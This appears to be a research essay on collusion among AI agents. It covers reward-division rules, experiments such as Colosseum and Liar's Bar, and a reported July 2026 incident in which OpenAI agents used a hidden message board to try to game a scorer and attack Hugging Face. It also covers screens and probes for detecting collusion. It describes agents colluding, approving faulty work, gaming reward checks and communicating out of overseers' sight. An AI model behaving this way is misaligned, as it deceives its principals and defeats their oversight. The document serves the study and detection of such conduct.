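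| Credit rule | Extra credit for each agent if all three are needed | Extra credit for the reviewer and first coder if only they are needed | Extra credit for the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the team's score | 10 | 10 each | 10 |
| CORA's division | 10 | 10 each | 10 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 15 each | 0 |
| Nucleolus | 10 | 15 each | 0 |
| Difference reward | 30 | 30 each | 0 |

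The Shapley value adds up across tasks, so an agent's credit for a partly fake score is its credit for the honest part plus its credit for the fake part. It therefore gives credit for the fake part to exactly the agents that were necessary for it. An equal split also rewards the bystander, who then stands to lose that reward by reporting the others. CORA also splits credit equally here, because the equal split is just inside the core and CORA's penalty for unequal credit favours it over the other stable splits. Difference rewards give cheats the most, since each necessary participant gets the entire fake gain.

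### What entrenches collusion

Collusion is entrenched if the agents have a stable way to share the proceeds and nobody who knows about the collusion would gain by ending it. The example suggests four conditions that together entrench collusion.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Agents can raise the score without adding value | There is no collusion gain to share |
| Raising it takes several of them | An agent can cheat alone, and a large gain may split the team |
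| Everyone who could report it shares in the proceeds | A witness loses nothing by reporting |
| The principal divides measured reward | Faking changes the score but not what the agents receive |

In the team that scores 90, the reviewer gets 10 of the fake gain. A bounty for reporting would have to exceed 10, or 30 if the coders can pay for the reviewer's silence with their own shares. If the reviewer's pay did not depend on the team's score and the coders could not pay it, any bounty would be enough.

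A reviewer may also go along with collusion without receiving a share of the reward, if the feedback punishes it for checking. *PROVE* (2026) describes two AI agents that check each other's work over ten rounds and remember the earlier ones. They may accept work only after reading its complete log, but the log runs to thousands of characters and they can exchange only a thousand. Each time an agent follows the rule, it has to reject the work, and is then told that its verdict was wrong because the work was correct.

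Dividing measured reward among the agents can do more damage than overpaying them for a fake. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a principal that gives each agent a share of the project's value. The smallest share that makes an agent work is its cost of working divided by the value it adds to the team. Suppose work costs each agent 10 and each adds 30 to the honest team of three. Each then needs a third of the value, which leaves the company with nothing. Each agent in a pair would need half, and a single agent would need everything, so the company can't profit from any team, even though the full team creates 60 at a cost of 30. The paper proves that in convex games there is no limit to how far the total surplus can exceed what the principal can keep.

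If the same agents can together fake 30 of the score, each appears to add 60, and paying each agent a sixth of the score seems to be enough. The company expects to pay 45 and keep 45. But an agent that works and helps with the fake is paid 15 and keeps 5 after the 10 that working costs it. If it helps with the fake but does no work, the score falls to 60 and it keeps its full sixth, which is 10. The other two have the same incentive, so all three fake without working, and the company pays 15 for a worthless program.

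### Does stability matter if no agent can leave?

The core applies when agents can leave the group, but during training they usually can't, because one developer runs all of them and uses each agent's credit to update its behaviour. Garrido-Merchán argues that when one party owns all the agents, the core is only "a diagnostic", and the Shapley value is a better learning signal because it always exists and changes smoothly. The core is the exact test only when the agents have separate owners who must decide whether to pool their efforts.

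For training, this objection is largely right, and a theorem by Ji and colleagues strengthens it. They show that, under certain assumptions about how the agents learn, how much a small update changes the probability of the team's joint action depends on the sum of the agents' advantages. To a first approximation, then, all rules whose credits add up to the team's advantage have the same effect, however they divide it. Suppose a successful fake has a team advantage of 30 and the learning rate is 0.01. The update multiplies the probability of repeating the fake by about e^0.3, or 1.35, whether three agents get a credit of 10 each or two get 15 each and the third gets none.

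An empty core doesn't prevent this either. When any two agents can fake 40, CORA gives each agent 33.3. This leaves every pair 3.3 short of its claim, but each agent still gets 13.3 more than it would for honest work. No pair can act on the shortfall, so training reinforces the fake as usual.

The choice of rule matters more when an attempt fails. In the example of the untested code, a shared advantage discouraged the coder from trying again, while CORA and the Shapley value encouraged the coder and penalized the reviewer. Rules that credit useful contributions more precisely could therefore help a team find a successful fake sooner. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

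Agents in training can't leave, but a reviewer can still reject bad code. A reward rule encourages this only if the reviewer earns more credit for rejecting the code than for approving it. If the fake requires all three agents, the reviewer's Shapley value is 30 for approving and 20 for rejecting. Every rule in the table has the same bias toward approval, because each starts from the team's score. A developer could remove the bias by scoring the reviewer against an independent check of the code.

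The core matters more when agents have different owners, such as self-driving cars made by different companies or AI agents that several firms lease to one client. The rewards may be money, and owners can withdraw their agents. A division of rewards outside the core gives some owners a reason to do so. A cheating team that needs all of its members can be harder to break up than an honest one.

Copies of one model that all pursue the team's score are at the other extreme. Their objective doesn't depend on which copy gets the credit, so they need no incentive to stay together. When any two agents can fake 40, separately owned agents have no stable way to share the 100, but copies with a common objective would still fake the score because 100 is more than 60. The planner and workers in *Who Deserves the Reward?* come close to this case, since they are one model with different instructions, and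 every update to one role changes the others. A developer can also train copies to compete, so sharing a model does not guarantee a common objective.

A similar problem arises when the model that checks the work is closely related to the one that does it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, calls this verifier–policy collusion. The two models drift together during training until the checker's approval is little evidence of the work's quality. The survey found only one remedy, using checkers from different model families, and describes it as brittle. Dividing the reward differently would not prevent collusion among copies that share one objective, because none of them is working for its own share.

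## Do AI agents collude in practice, and is shared reward the cause?

If shared reward sustains collusion, agents that share a score should collude more than agents that each earn their own. Researchers have seen AI agents collude, or come close to it, in several settings. In most of these, each agent pursued its own reward, so we learn more from the results about whether agents will collude than about why.

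### A private channel inside a cooperative team

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues gave teams of language-model agents three kinds of job: allocating software tickets, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. In the ticket job, the agents discuss their plans over several rounds, and then each can claim one ticket. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the effort those tickets require and whenever two agents claim the same one.

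The researchers told every agent to maximize the team's total, which is the sum of the amounts credited to individual agents. They used these credits to see which agents did well. They used the models as they were, without training them on either the total or the credits.

The main measure is regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have had by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If two agents with a private channel each have a regret of 1 and the other four each have a regret of 3, the pair's advantage is 2. For the second measure, an AI judge reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

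The researchers tested 19 models. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared these teams with teams that had only a public one. In one condition, the instructions stayed the same. In the other, the researchers told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximize its joint reward.

| Change from having no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction to collude |
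|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is close to what chance would give. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

The paper's significance tests support the same conclusion. With the channel alone, the coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25). The judge score rose by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the unprompted behavior mainly as attempted collusion, which is visible in what agents write but not reliably in what they do.

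Even "attempted" may be too strong. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point near the bottom of the scale may reflect ordinary teamwork. One message on a private channel reads that way: an agent says it will take a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner pick another to avoid duplicating work. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of giving two agents more room to talk.

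One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain from the channel in its actions. The researchers chose it for a closer look because its advantage had risen a lot in the first test, and they increased the number of randomly generated problems from 10 to 50. Its advantage rose by 2.18 on average, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They rightly call this result exploratory, because choosing a model with one of the largest effects out of 19 partly selects for luck, and the 50 problems seem to include the 10 that led them to choose it. Larger models tended to show less of this behaviour than smaller ones.

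### Planning to collude and failing

Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". With Kimi-K2-Instruct, for example, the two colluders did little better when they were allowed to choose first, so they were missing better tickets that were available rather than losing them to other agents.

Some colluders also failed to settle who gets what, a problem that bidding rings solve with a knockout. The researchers had colluders try to talk the other agents into worse choices by posing as organizers, trading favours or giving misleading advice that sounded helpful. Misleading advice worked most consistently. The other two tactics sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same ticket, which raised their regret to more than 2.6 times its usual level.

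A coalition's success depended heavily on which agents were in it. In the hospital job, most agents run a department, but one, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. Coalitions that included the provisioner had a regret (where 0 is the best possible result) of only 0.02 to 0.08, while those made up only of departments had 0.20 to 0.32. When the aim was to damage the whole system, whatever the consequences, coalitions with the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with less than 0.10 in normal operation. The provisioner's position is much like that of the reviewer in the earlier example, because nothing ships without the reviewer.

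These experiments don't show that shared reward causes collusion, and in this setting sharing should discourage it. Suppose two agents gain 2 each by colluding, and each of the other four loses 2 as a result. The team's total falls by 4, so if all six agents really split the total equally, each colluder would lose 0.67 by colluding. The previous section describes a different danger, in which the whole team gains by raising a score that no longer reflects the value of its work.

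The hospital job may contain an opportunity of that kind. A hospital earns 15 for each unit of supplies it sends to another hospital, so in principle two hospitals could raise the team's score by passing the same supplies back and forth without treating anyone. The researchers don't report looking for this. They assume in their measures that the joint reward is what the principal wants, so a team that inflated it would appear to be doing well.

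### Markets where each firm keeps its own profit

Collusion between learning programs predates language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2005 finding that programs following simple adaptive rules could drift towards monopoly output when they competed on quantity. Later work found that simple learning algorithms could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating, although how stable those prices were depended on the timing of the algorithms' moves and what they could observe.

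*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024) studied the same question in language models. The agents ran firms that sold several products, and they chose how much of each to produce. They sought profit and remembered earlier rounds but couldn't talk to each other. They still divided the market, with firms concentrating on different products at consumers' expense. Competition authorities treat agreements to divide markets as illegal.

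A small example shows why this can work without communication or side payments. Suppose two firms can both make two products at zero cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total amount on sale. If they compete in both, each firm earns 16 per product, or 32 in total. If each makes only one product and leaves the other to its rival, each earns 36. Each firm keeps the profit from its own product, so the gains are already divided, and cheating is easy to spot because any sale of the rival's product breaks the arrangement. Cheating is still tempting because a firm that enters its rival's market earns an extra 9 that round. If competition then returns, it earns 4 less in every later round, so it needs a discount factor of at least 9/13, or about 0.69, to stay out.

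Specialization alone does not prove collusion, because firms would also specialize in an efficient market if each made one of the products more cheaply than the other firm. The test is whether prices are higher than they would be if each firm were ready to enter the other's market.

Similar behaviour has appeared in other market experiments. Lin and colleagues note that language models charged collusive prices without being told to collude or being able to communicate. Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model sellers can coordinate in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. *Institutional AI* builds on Lin and colleagues' market to test governance rules.

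In all of these markets, the firms or sellers pursue their own profit, so shared reward is not necessary for collusion, as the lysine cartel had already shown. Pooling rewards should lower the patience threshold for collusion, but these experiments can't test this because they never pool rewards.

### Agents that accept an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz asked the narrower question of whether an agent will use a means of colluding if someone offers it. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. Two players who never challenge each other can therefore bluff more safely than the rest. The other game is a text version of Cleanup, the game with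 apples and a polluted river, in which players can also freeze a rival for five steps.

The researchers offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair, and told it that the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Each player kept its own score, and the tools didn't change how players earned points.

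Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offers.

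The near-universal acceptance is weak evidence that the models are inclined to collude, because the same ten models also accepted fair tools, which every player could have, at least 95% of the time. Qwen's answers are more informative because it accepted the fair tools and refused the openly unfair ones.

Accepting a tool also didn't guarantee an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but 97% of the time it chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. A single model that refuses can block many attempts if the others keep choosing it.

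The researchers used four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the games. Once two players had a tool, they coordinated against the others and opened a lasting gap in scores. This coordination is partly built into the hint condition, because the two players in Liar's Bar get hints not to challenge each other. The secret channel is the better test, since the players write their own messages.

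In one part of the study, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. All eight models with publicly available weights behaved exactly as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, but its acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. So pressure to score well makes some models more willing to collude, but these agents were told to maximize their own scores and did not share rewards.

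### The OpenAI agents' message board

The largest known case of AI agents working together against their developer's intentions happened in July 2026, during a test that wasn't designed to study collusion. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for each other.

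According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

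Each agent had its own task and its own score, and many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents on the board mostly looked for a general way to make the automated scorer accept work that broke its rules.

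The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
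| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents hoped to gain something for their own task, and a minority had helping others as a secondary reason.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would examine how they had found their answers, but OpenAI hadn't included that check. Many already had an answer that would have passed. OpenAI concludes that their efforts didn't improve their scores, so the collusion gain was zero, although the agents expected it to be large.

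The agents didn't need a stable way to divide this expected gain, because a trick that fooled the scorer for one of them would fool it for all of them. A bidding ring that saves 8 on an auction, by contrast, has to divide the 8. The agents still had a free-rider problem, because each would have done best to let others do the research and take the risks. But Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free riding. Agents usually shared what they learned, even when sharing did nothing for their own task.

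Some agents went further and ran experiments that could end their own runs or make them fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded, "own utility maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and then seems to have gone through with it after a reminder that the results could save hundreds of others.

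Cartel theory has difficulty explaining these sacrifices, because nobody can punish an agent that is about to stop running, and such an agent had no share in the others' scores. Part of the explanation is that many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer that they believed would disqualify them. Recruiters used this as an argument for volunteering. Agents still weighed their own scores at least some of the time. The agent that proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

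How OpenAI trained the models may explain the rest. It trains some of them to work with other agents through an official tool. According to its technical report on the incident, agents without this tool improvised their own channels in rare cases during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from settings with the official tool, where collaboration is rewarded. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

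In its explanation, OpenAI doesn't say how it divided reward between agents in that training. If a team shared one score, agents could have learned to cooperate from shared reward and kept doing so on the message board when they no longer shared any. But individual rewards could also have taught the habit. In OpenAI's example, an agent posts the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another, an exchange that can raise each side's own score.

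The agents' tendency to do what other agents asked also contributed. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics. But across about 1,300 records of agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

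### What would isolate the effect of shared reward

None of these studies changes the sharing rule while keeping the task the same.

| Setting | Reward each agent pursued | Why it can't isolate the effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum*, channel only | The whole team's total | Every team had the same rule |
| *Colosseum*, told to collude | The two colluders' total | The instruction also told them to form a secret coalition |
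| Market division | The firm's own profit | The firms had no common pool |
| Liar's Bar and Cleanup | The player's own score | The players had no common pool |
| OpenAI's message board | Its own task's score | There was no comparison group, and the reward rule in training is unknown |

The second row comes closest. Two agents switched from pursuing the team's total to pursuing the pair's total, and both measures of collusion rose in 15 of the 19 models. But the agents were also told to join a secret coalition, which may change their behavior whatever the reward. In a cleaner version, the two agents would be told only that they will split their combined credit.

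The best evidence on the effect of reward sharing itself still comes from an experiment with human participants, in which Benndorf and Odenkirchen varied shareholdings while keeping the market the same. Repeating it with language models would be an inexpensive first step.

It would not cover oversight, where the damage comes from a reviewer that goes along with bad work. For that, researchers could use the team of two coders and a reviewer. They would plant known faults in some of the files, so that they could tell real value from measured reward. A coder would earn 10 for each of its files that the reviewer approves, and the reviewer would earn 3 for each faulty file it rejects. All three agents would put a fraction a of their earnings into a pool and divide it equally. For each faulty file, the reviewer then receives

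10a/3 if it approves, and 3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a if it rejects.

Approving earns more reward once a is above 9/16, or about 56%. The researchers would run the same files with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reward pooled. They would keep the model, instructions and available messages the same, except for the stated percentage.

If shared reward is the cause, the reviewer should start approving faulty files when between 50% and 75% of the reward is pooled. If it approves as many when nothing is pooled, it is careless or agreeable. A jump at 25% would suggest that it responds to the idea of being on a team, because at that level it still earns more by rejecting. Repeating the experiment without a channel between the coders and the reviewer would show whether the agents need to talk to collude, or whether the reward rule is enough.

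A second round could keep the full pool and change only how the agents divide it. With an equal split, the coder whose file is sound receives 3.33 each time the reviewer approves the other coder's faulty file. Under the Shapley value, that coder receives nothing, and the reviewer and the other coder receive 5 each. If the division matters, the coder with the sound file should be more willing to report the fault under the Shapley value.

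The researchers would also need to train some teams on these rewards, since describing a reward to a model may affect it differently from many rounds of reinforcement. They would need more runs than *Colosseum* used for most models. *Colosseum* found an effect of about 0.29 standard deviations for GPT-4.1-mini, and detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes roughly 95 paired runs per model.

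## Which statistical tests for cartels would work on AI agents?

In that experiment, the researchers would know which files were faulty because they had planted them. A principal whose agents are doing real work has to find collusion without knowing the answer in advance. Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, so they use screens, which are statistical tests that flag behaviour more likely under collusion than without it. Harrington (2021) explains in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies* that a screen identifies markets that deserve an investigation but doesn't provide evidence that would convince a court.

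AI teams are harder to screen than markets in two ways. Most screens compare behaviour with what would be expected under competition, but agents in a team are supposed to coordinate, so there is no competitive price or bid to use as a baseline. Agents built on the same model also behave alike without agreeing on anything. But an investigator can read everything the agents wrote, run the same job again and replace one agent to see what changes, which isn't possible with a cartel of companies.

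### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes, each one team's attempt at a job, and the agents collude in 1% of them. A screen detects 90% of the collusive episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 collusive episodes and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged episodes are collusive, so if the company punished every flagged team, most of the teams it punished would be honest.

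Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of flagged episodes that are collusive to 48%, while catching the last ten collusive episodes would raise it only to 17%.

A second test can also help. Each flag from this screen multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they are 18 to 99 after one flag and 324 to 99 after two, a probability of 77%. But this works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both treat neatly divided work as suspicious, both would flag an honest team that divides its work neatly.

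### Steady prices and taking turns

Cartel prices often change less than competitive ones, perhaps because the members have to agree on every change. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%. The standard deviation divided by the average, a common statistic in screens for unusually steady prices, therefore rose to at least 3.6 times its earlier level. They then looked for areas around Louisville where petrol prices were unusually steady between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

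A variance screen needs only a record of prices. Looking for high prices is harder, because an investigator has to know what the price should have been, which depends on costs that are difficult to observe. *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, by Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor, makes this point and adds that a good screen should be costly to avoid even for a cartel that knows about it.

A control group can sometimes replace cost data. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari give the example of New York in the 1980s, where organized crime ran a concrete club that rigged bids on contracts over $2 million. Concrete cost 70% more there than in other American cities, a much larger gap than for most goods.

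Both methods should work on AI agents that set prices in a market, although nobody knows whether colluding agents keep prices as steady as human cartels do. Inside a team, steadiness is weak evidence of collusion, because a reviewer that approves 98% of files may be colluding with the coders, or the coders may be good. The control group method suits teams better, since a company can give the same job to differently composed teams and compare the results.

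Bidders can also share the gains by taking turns to win. If four equally strong firms compete for eight contracts, there is about a 1 in 2,700 chance that each wins one of the first four and that they then win the next four in the same order. The screen needs only the winner of each contract, so the data are easy to get. But competing firms sometimes take turns too, since a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one.

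Taking turns is usually a sensible way for a team to divide work, but trading favours would be more suspicious. To test for this, the company could assign reviewers at random and plant the same faults in different agents' files. Suppose a reviewer then approves 40% of the faulty files from agents that recently approved its own work, but only 10% of those from agents that rejected it. Random assignment makes this gap hard to explain by the difficulty of the files. The comparison gives the company its own benchmark, so it doesn't need to know how competing agents would have behaved.

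### Bids that move together

The economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests in 2003 and applied them to bids for road repairs in the American Midwest. Both tests start by predicting each firm's bid from factors that affect its costs, such as its distance from the site and how busy it is. The independence test then checks whether the parts of the bids that these factors don't explain are unrelated, as they should be if the firms compete. If one firm's bid is unexpectedly high whenever another's is, the two may be coordinating.

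The exchangeability test compares how a firm responds to different rivals. If firm A bids 5 less when firm B is close to the site, but doesn't lower its bid when firm C is equally close, A may be treating C as a partner. Both tests need good data on costs, because a cost the investigator missed, such as a rise in asphalt prices, can push all bids up together.

A shared model has the same effect as a missed cost. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same fault 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and see the same files, both might miss it 8% of the time without exchanging a message. The independence test would flag them, along with almost every other team of copies.

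But this dependence can be harmful. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers two firms whose bidding agents use the same underlying model and never communicate. Suppose each agent's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller gets an average of 66.7 if the bids are independent and 50 if they always match. Each agent's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that compares one agent's bids with a competitive benchmark can't detect the loss.

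The independence test would detect correlated behavior, but it couldn't show whether the agents had agreed on anything. The seller loses the same amount either way, though the remedy differs. Cutting off communication could stop an agreement, but it wouldn't stop two copies of the same model from making similar choices.

An investigator who can rerun the agents can separate the effect of communication from the errors that two copies would share anyway. Suppose both reviewers miss 8% of faults when they work in isolation and 12% when they can talk. The 8% is the benchmark for two copies with no agreement, and the extra 4 points come from communication. Those points may not come from collusion, because one reviewer might have honestly persuaded the other that a fault was harmless.

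The exchangeability test needs less adjustment. A company can show a reviewer the same file under different coders' names and see whether the verdict changes. A reviewer might reasonably trust a coder with a better record, so the fairest comparison is between coders with equally good records.

### Passing up profit

In 2022, Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner published a screen for cartels that investigators can use without knowing firms' costs. Suppose a firm wins contracts at 100, and the next-lowest bid is almost always above 105. It could have bid 103, won nearly all the same contracts and earned 3 more on each, whatever its costs were. A firm bidding for itself should not keep missing this opportunity. A cartel might leave the gap deliberately, so that the chosen winner doesn't lose by accident.

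According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), the method works out what competing firms would have to believe about their chances of winning, and checks this against every firm's bidding history. Chassang and his co-authors applied it to real procurement auctions. It complements screens for suspiciously close bids, because a cartel that keeps its bids apart to avoid those screens may create the gap that this method detects.

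Hartline and colleagues audit pricing algorithms by measuring regret, as *Colosseum* does. Here, regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by changing only its own prices. A seller with almost no regret is responding to its rivals as well as it can, and they treat that as sufficient to show that it isn't colluding.

In one of their examples, each buyer values two sellers' products at random amounts between 0 and 1, and the sellers' costs are 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they compete, and 0.60 and 0.66 if they collude. At the collusive prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per buyer. It could earn 0.177 by cutting its price to 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006.

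The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret:

regret = the maximum over σ of the average of [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the seller's price in round t, uₜ is its profit in that round as a function of its price, and σ is a rule that replaces each price the seller used with another. A weaker version compares the seller's record only with the best single price. That version can miss collusion if a seller recognizes buyers who won't pay much. The seller can charge them 0.30 and charge everyone else the collusive 0.66. No single price would earn more, but replacing 0.66 with 0.60 every time would.

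The audit needs the seller's prices, its sales and the probability its algorithm assigned to each price. The 2024 version also requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the worst case for prices the seller never tried. The evidence for the audit comes from theory and simulations, not from real cartels.

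A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. If the first seller's cost were 0.26 instead of 0.10, 0.60 would be its best price, so an auditor who accepted any cost up to 0.26 would find no regret. In the 2025 paper's simulations, sellers using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, could charge collusive prices and still pass if the auditor allowed too wide a range of costs.

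For AI agents that compete on price, a regret audit is the best of the market screens. It tests one agent at a time, doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, and doesn't penalize agents for responding to the same news. Two copies of an agent that charge the same price can both pass, as long as neither could earn more by changing only its own price.

When a team shares a reward, the audit can clear a colluding agent and flag an honest one. In the earlier example of a fake that needs all three agents, the Shapley value gives the reviewer 10 more for approving the fake than for rejecting it, so a colluding reviewer has no regret and an honest one has a regret of 10. The audit would have to measure how much the principal loses from the agents' choices, instead of how much the agents lose. *Colosseum*'s version of regret wouldn't work, because it assumes the team's score is accurate.

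*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) proposes building a collusion test into the agents' contract. In its model, a principal sees two agents' output but not their effort. The pay for each unit of output falls as the agents' total output rises, so they gain by jointly holding back. In a simple case, each exerts an effort of 0.25 if they compete and 0.17 if they collude. The principal averages each agent's output over many rounds and penalizes both agents if both averages are too far from the competitive level.

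The test takes many rounds because luck affects each agent's output. If the noise in each agent's output spans a range of 1 and the principal allows a deviation of 0.04, the principal needs about 1,500 rounds to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 2% for each agent. Aguiar and colleagues show that the principal can deter collusion if the relationship continues indefinitely, but that agents can gain from colluding if it lasts a fixed number of rounds. The principal must also know what each agent would produce under competition, and a company with a cooperative team doesn't have that information.

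### Screens trained on known cartels

Investigators can also train an algorithm to recognize cartels. In 2019, Martin Huber and David Imhof calculated several screens for Swiss construction tenders, including measures of how close together the bids were. They trained machine-learning models on tenders known to be collusive or competitive, and the models classified more than 80% of the tenders correctly. That accuracy is useful when collusion is common. But if a model misclassified 20% of collusive episodes and 20% of competitive ones, and 1% of all episodes were collusive, only about 4% of the episodes it flagged would be collusive.

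Cartels that include only some of the bidders are harder to detect because the honest bids obscure the pattern. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), by Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, addresses this with a larger set of screens. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, reports that screens calculated for subgroups of bidders remain informative when only some bidders collude, and that models trained in one country can work well in others. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) applies neural networks that learn from the links between data points.

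Subgroup screens would suit AI teams, where two agents may collude against the rest. But a team of ten has 45 pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest team will produce more than two false alarms on average, so the threshold has to be much stricter.

These models need examples of known collusion. Regulators get them from past prosecutions, but AI agents have no such record. Developers can produce thousands of examples by telling agents to collude, but a model trained on them may learn to recognize the instruction rather than the collusion itself. Recent work on detecting collusion inside AI models has run into this problem.

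### Reading agents' internal activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognize a pattern in them. Rose and colleagues train a probe to distinguish agents that collude from agents that don't, then combine the probe's scores for all the agents in the group.

Suppose four agents have scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and −0.2. One statistic that Rose and colleagues use is the highest score, 3.0, which suits a case where one agent stands out. Another is the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two, 2.8 − 0 = 2.8, which suits a pair that stands apart from the rest. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, in case hidden signals change how they process the same conversation. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and different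 tests did best on different models and tasks.

They trained the probes on simulated committees in which two of four members had instructions to steer a vote, then tested the probes on blackjack games. In these games, one agent counts cards and uses a code hidden in ordinary conversation to tell a partner when to bet more. They report AUROC, the probability that a random collusive episode scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best statistic for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

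AI monitors that read the conversation did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusive when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

The probes did worse on other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a stock. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of collusive episodes. It would flag 137 of the company's 10,000 episodes, and 38 of those would be real cases. The probes did worse still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a setting much like the one in *PROVE*, where two agents can't exchange enough text to check each other's work, three of the five methods were no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

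*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) gives a likely reason. In earlier tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The paper's version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

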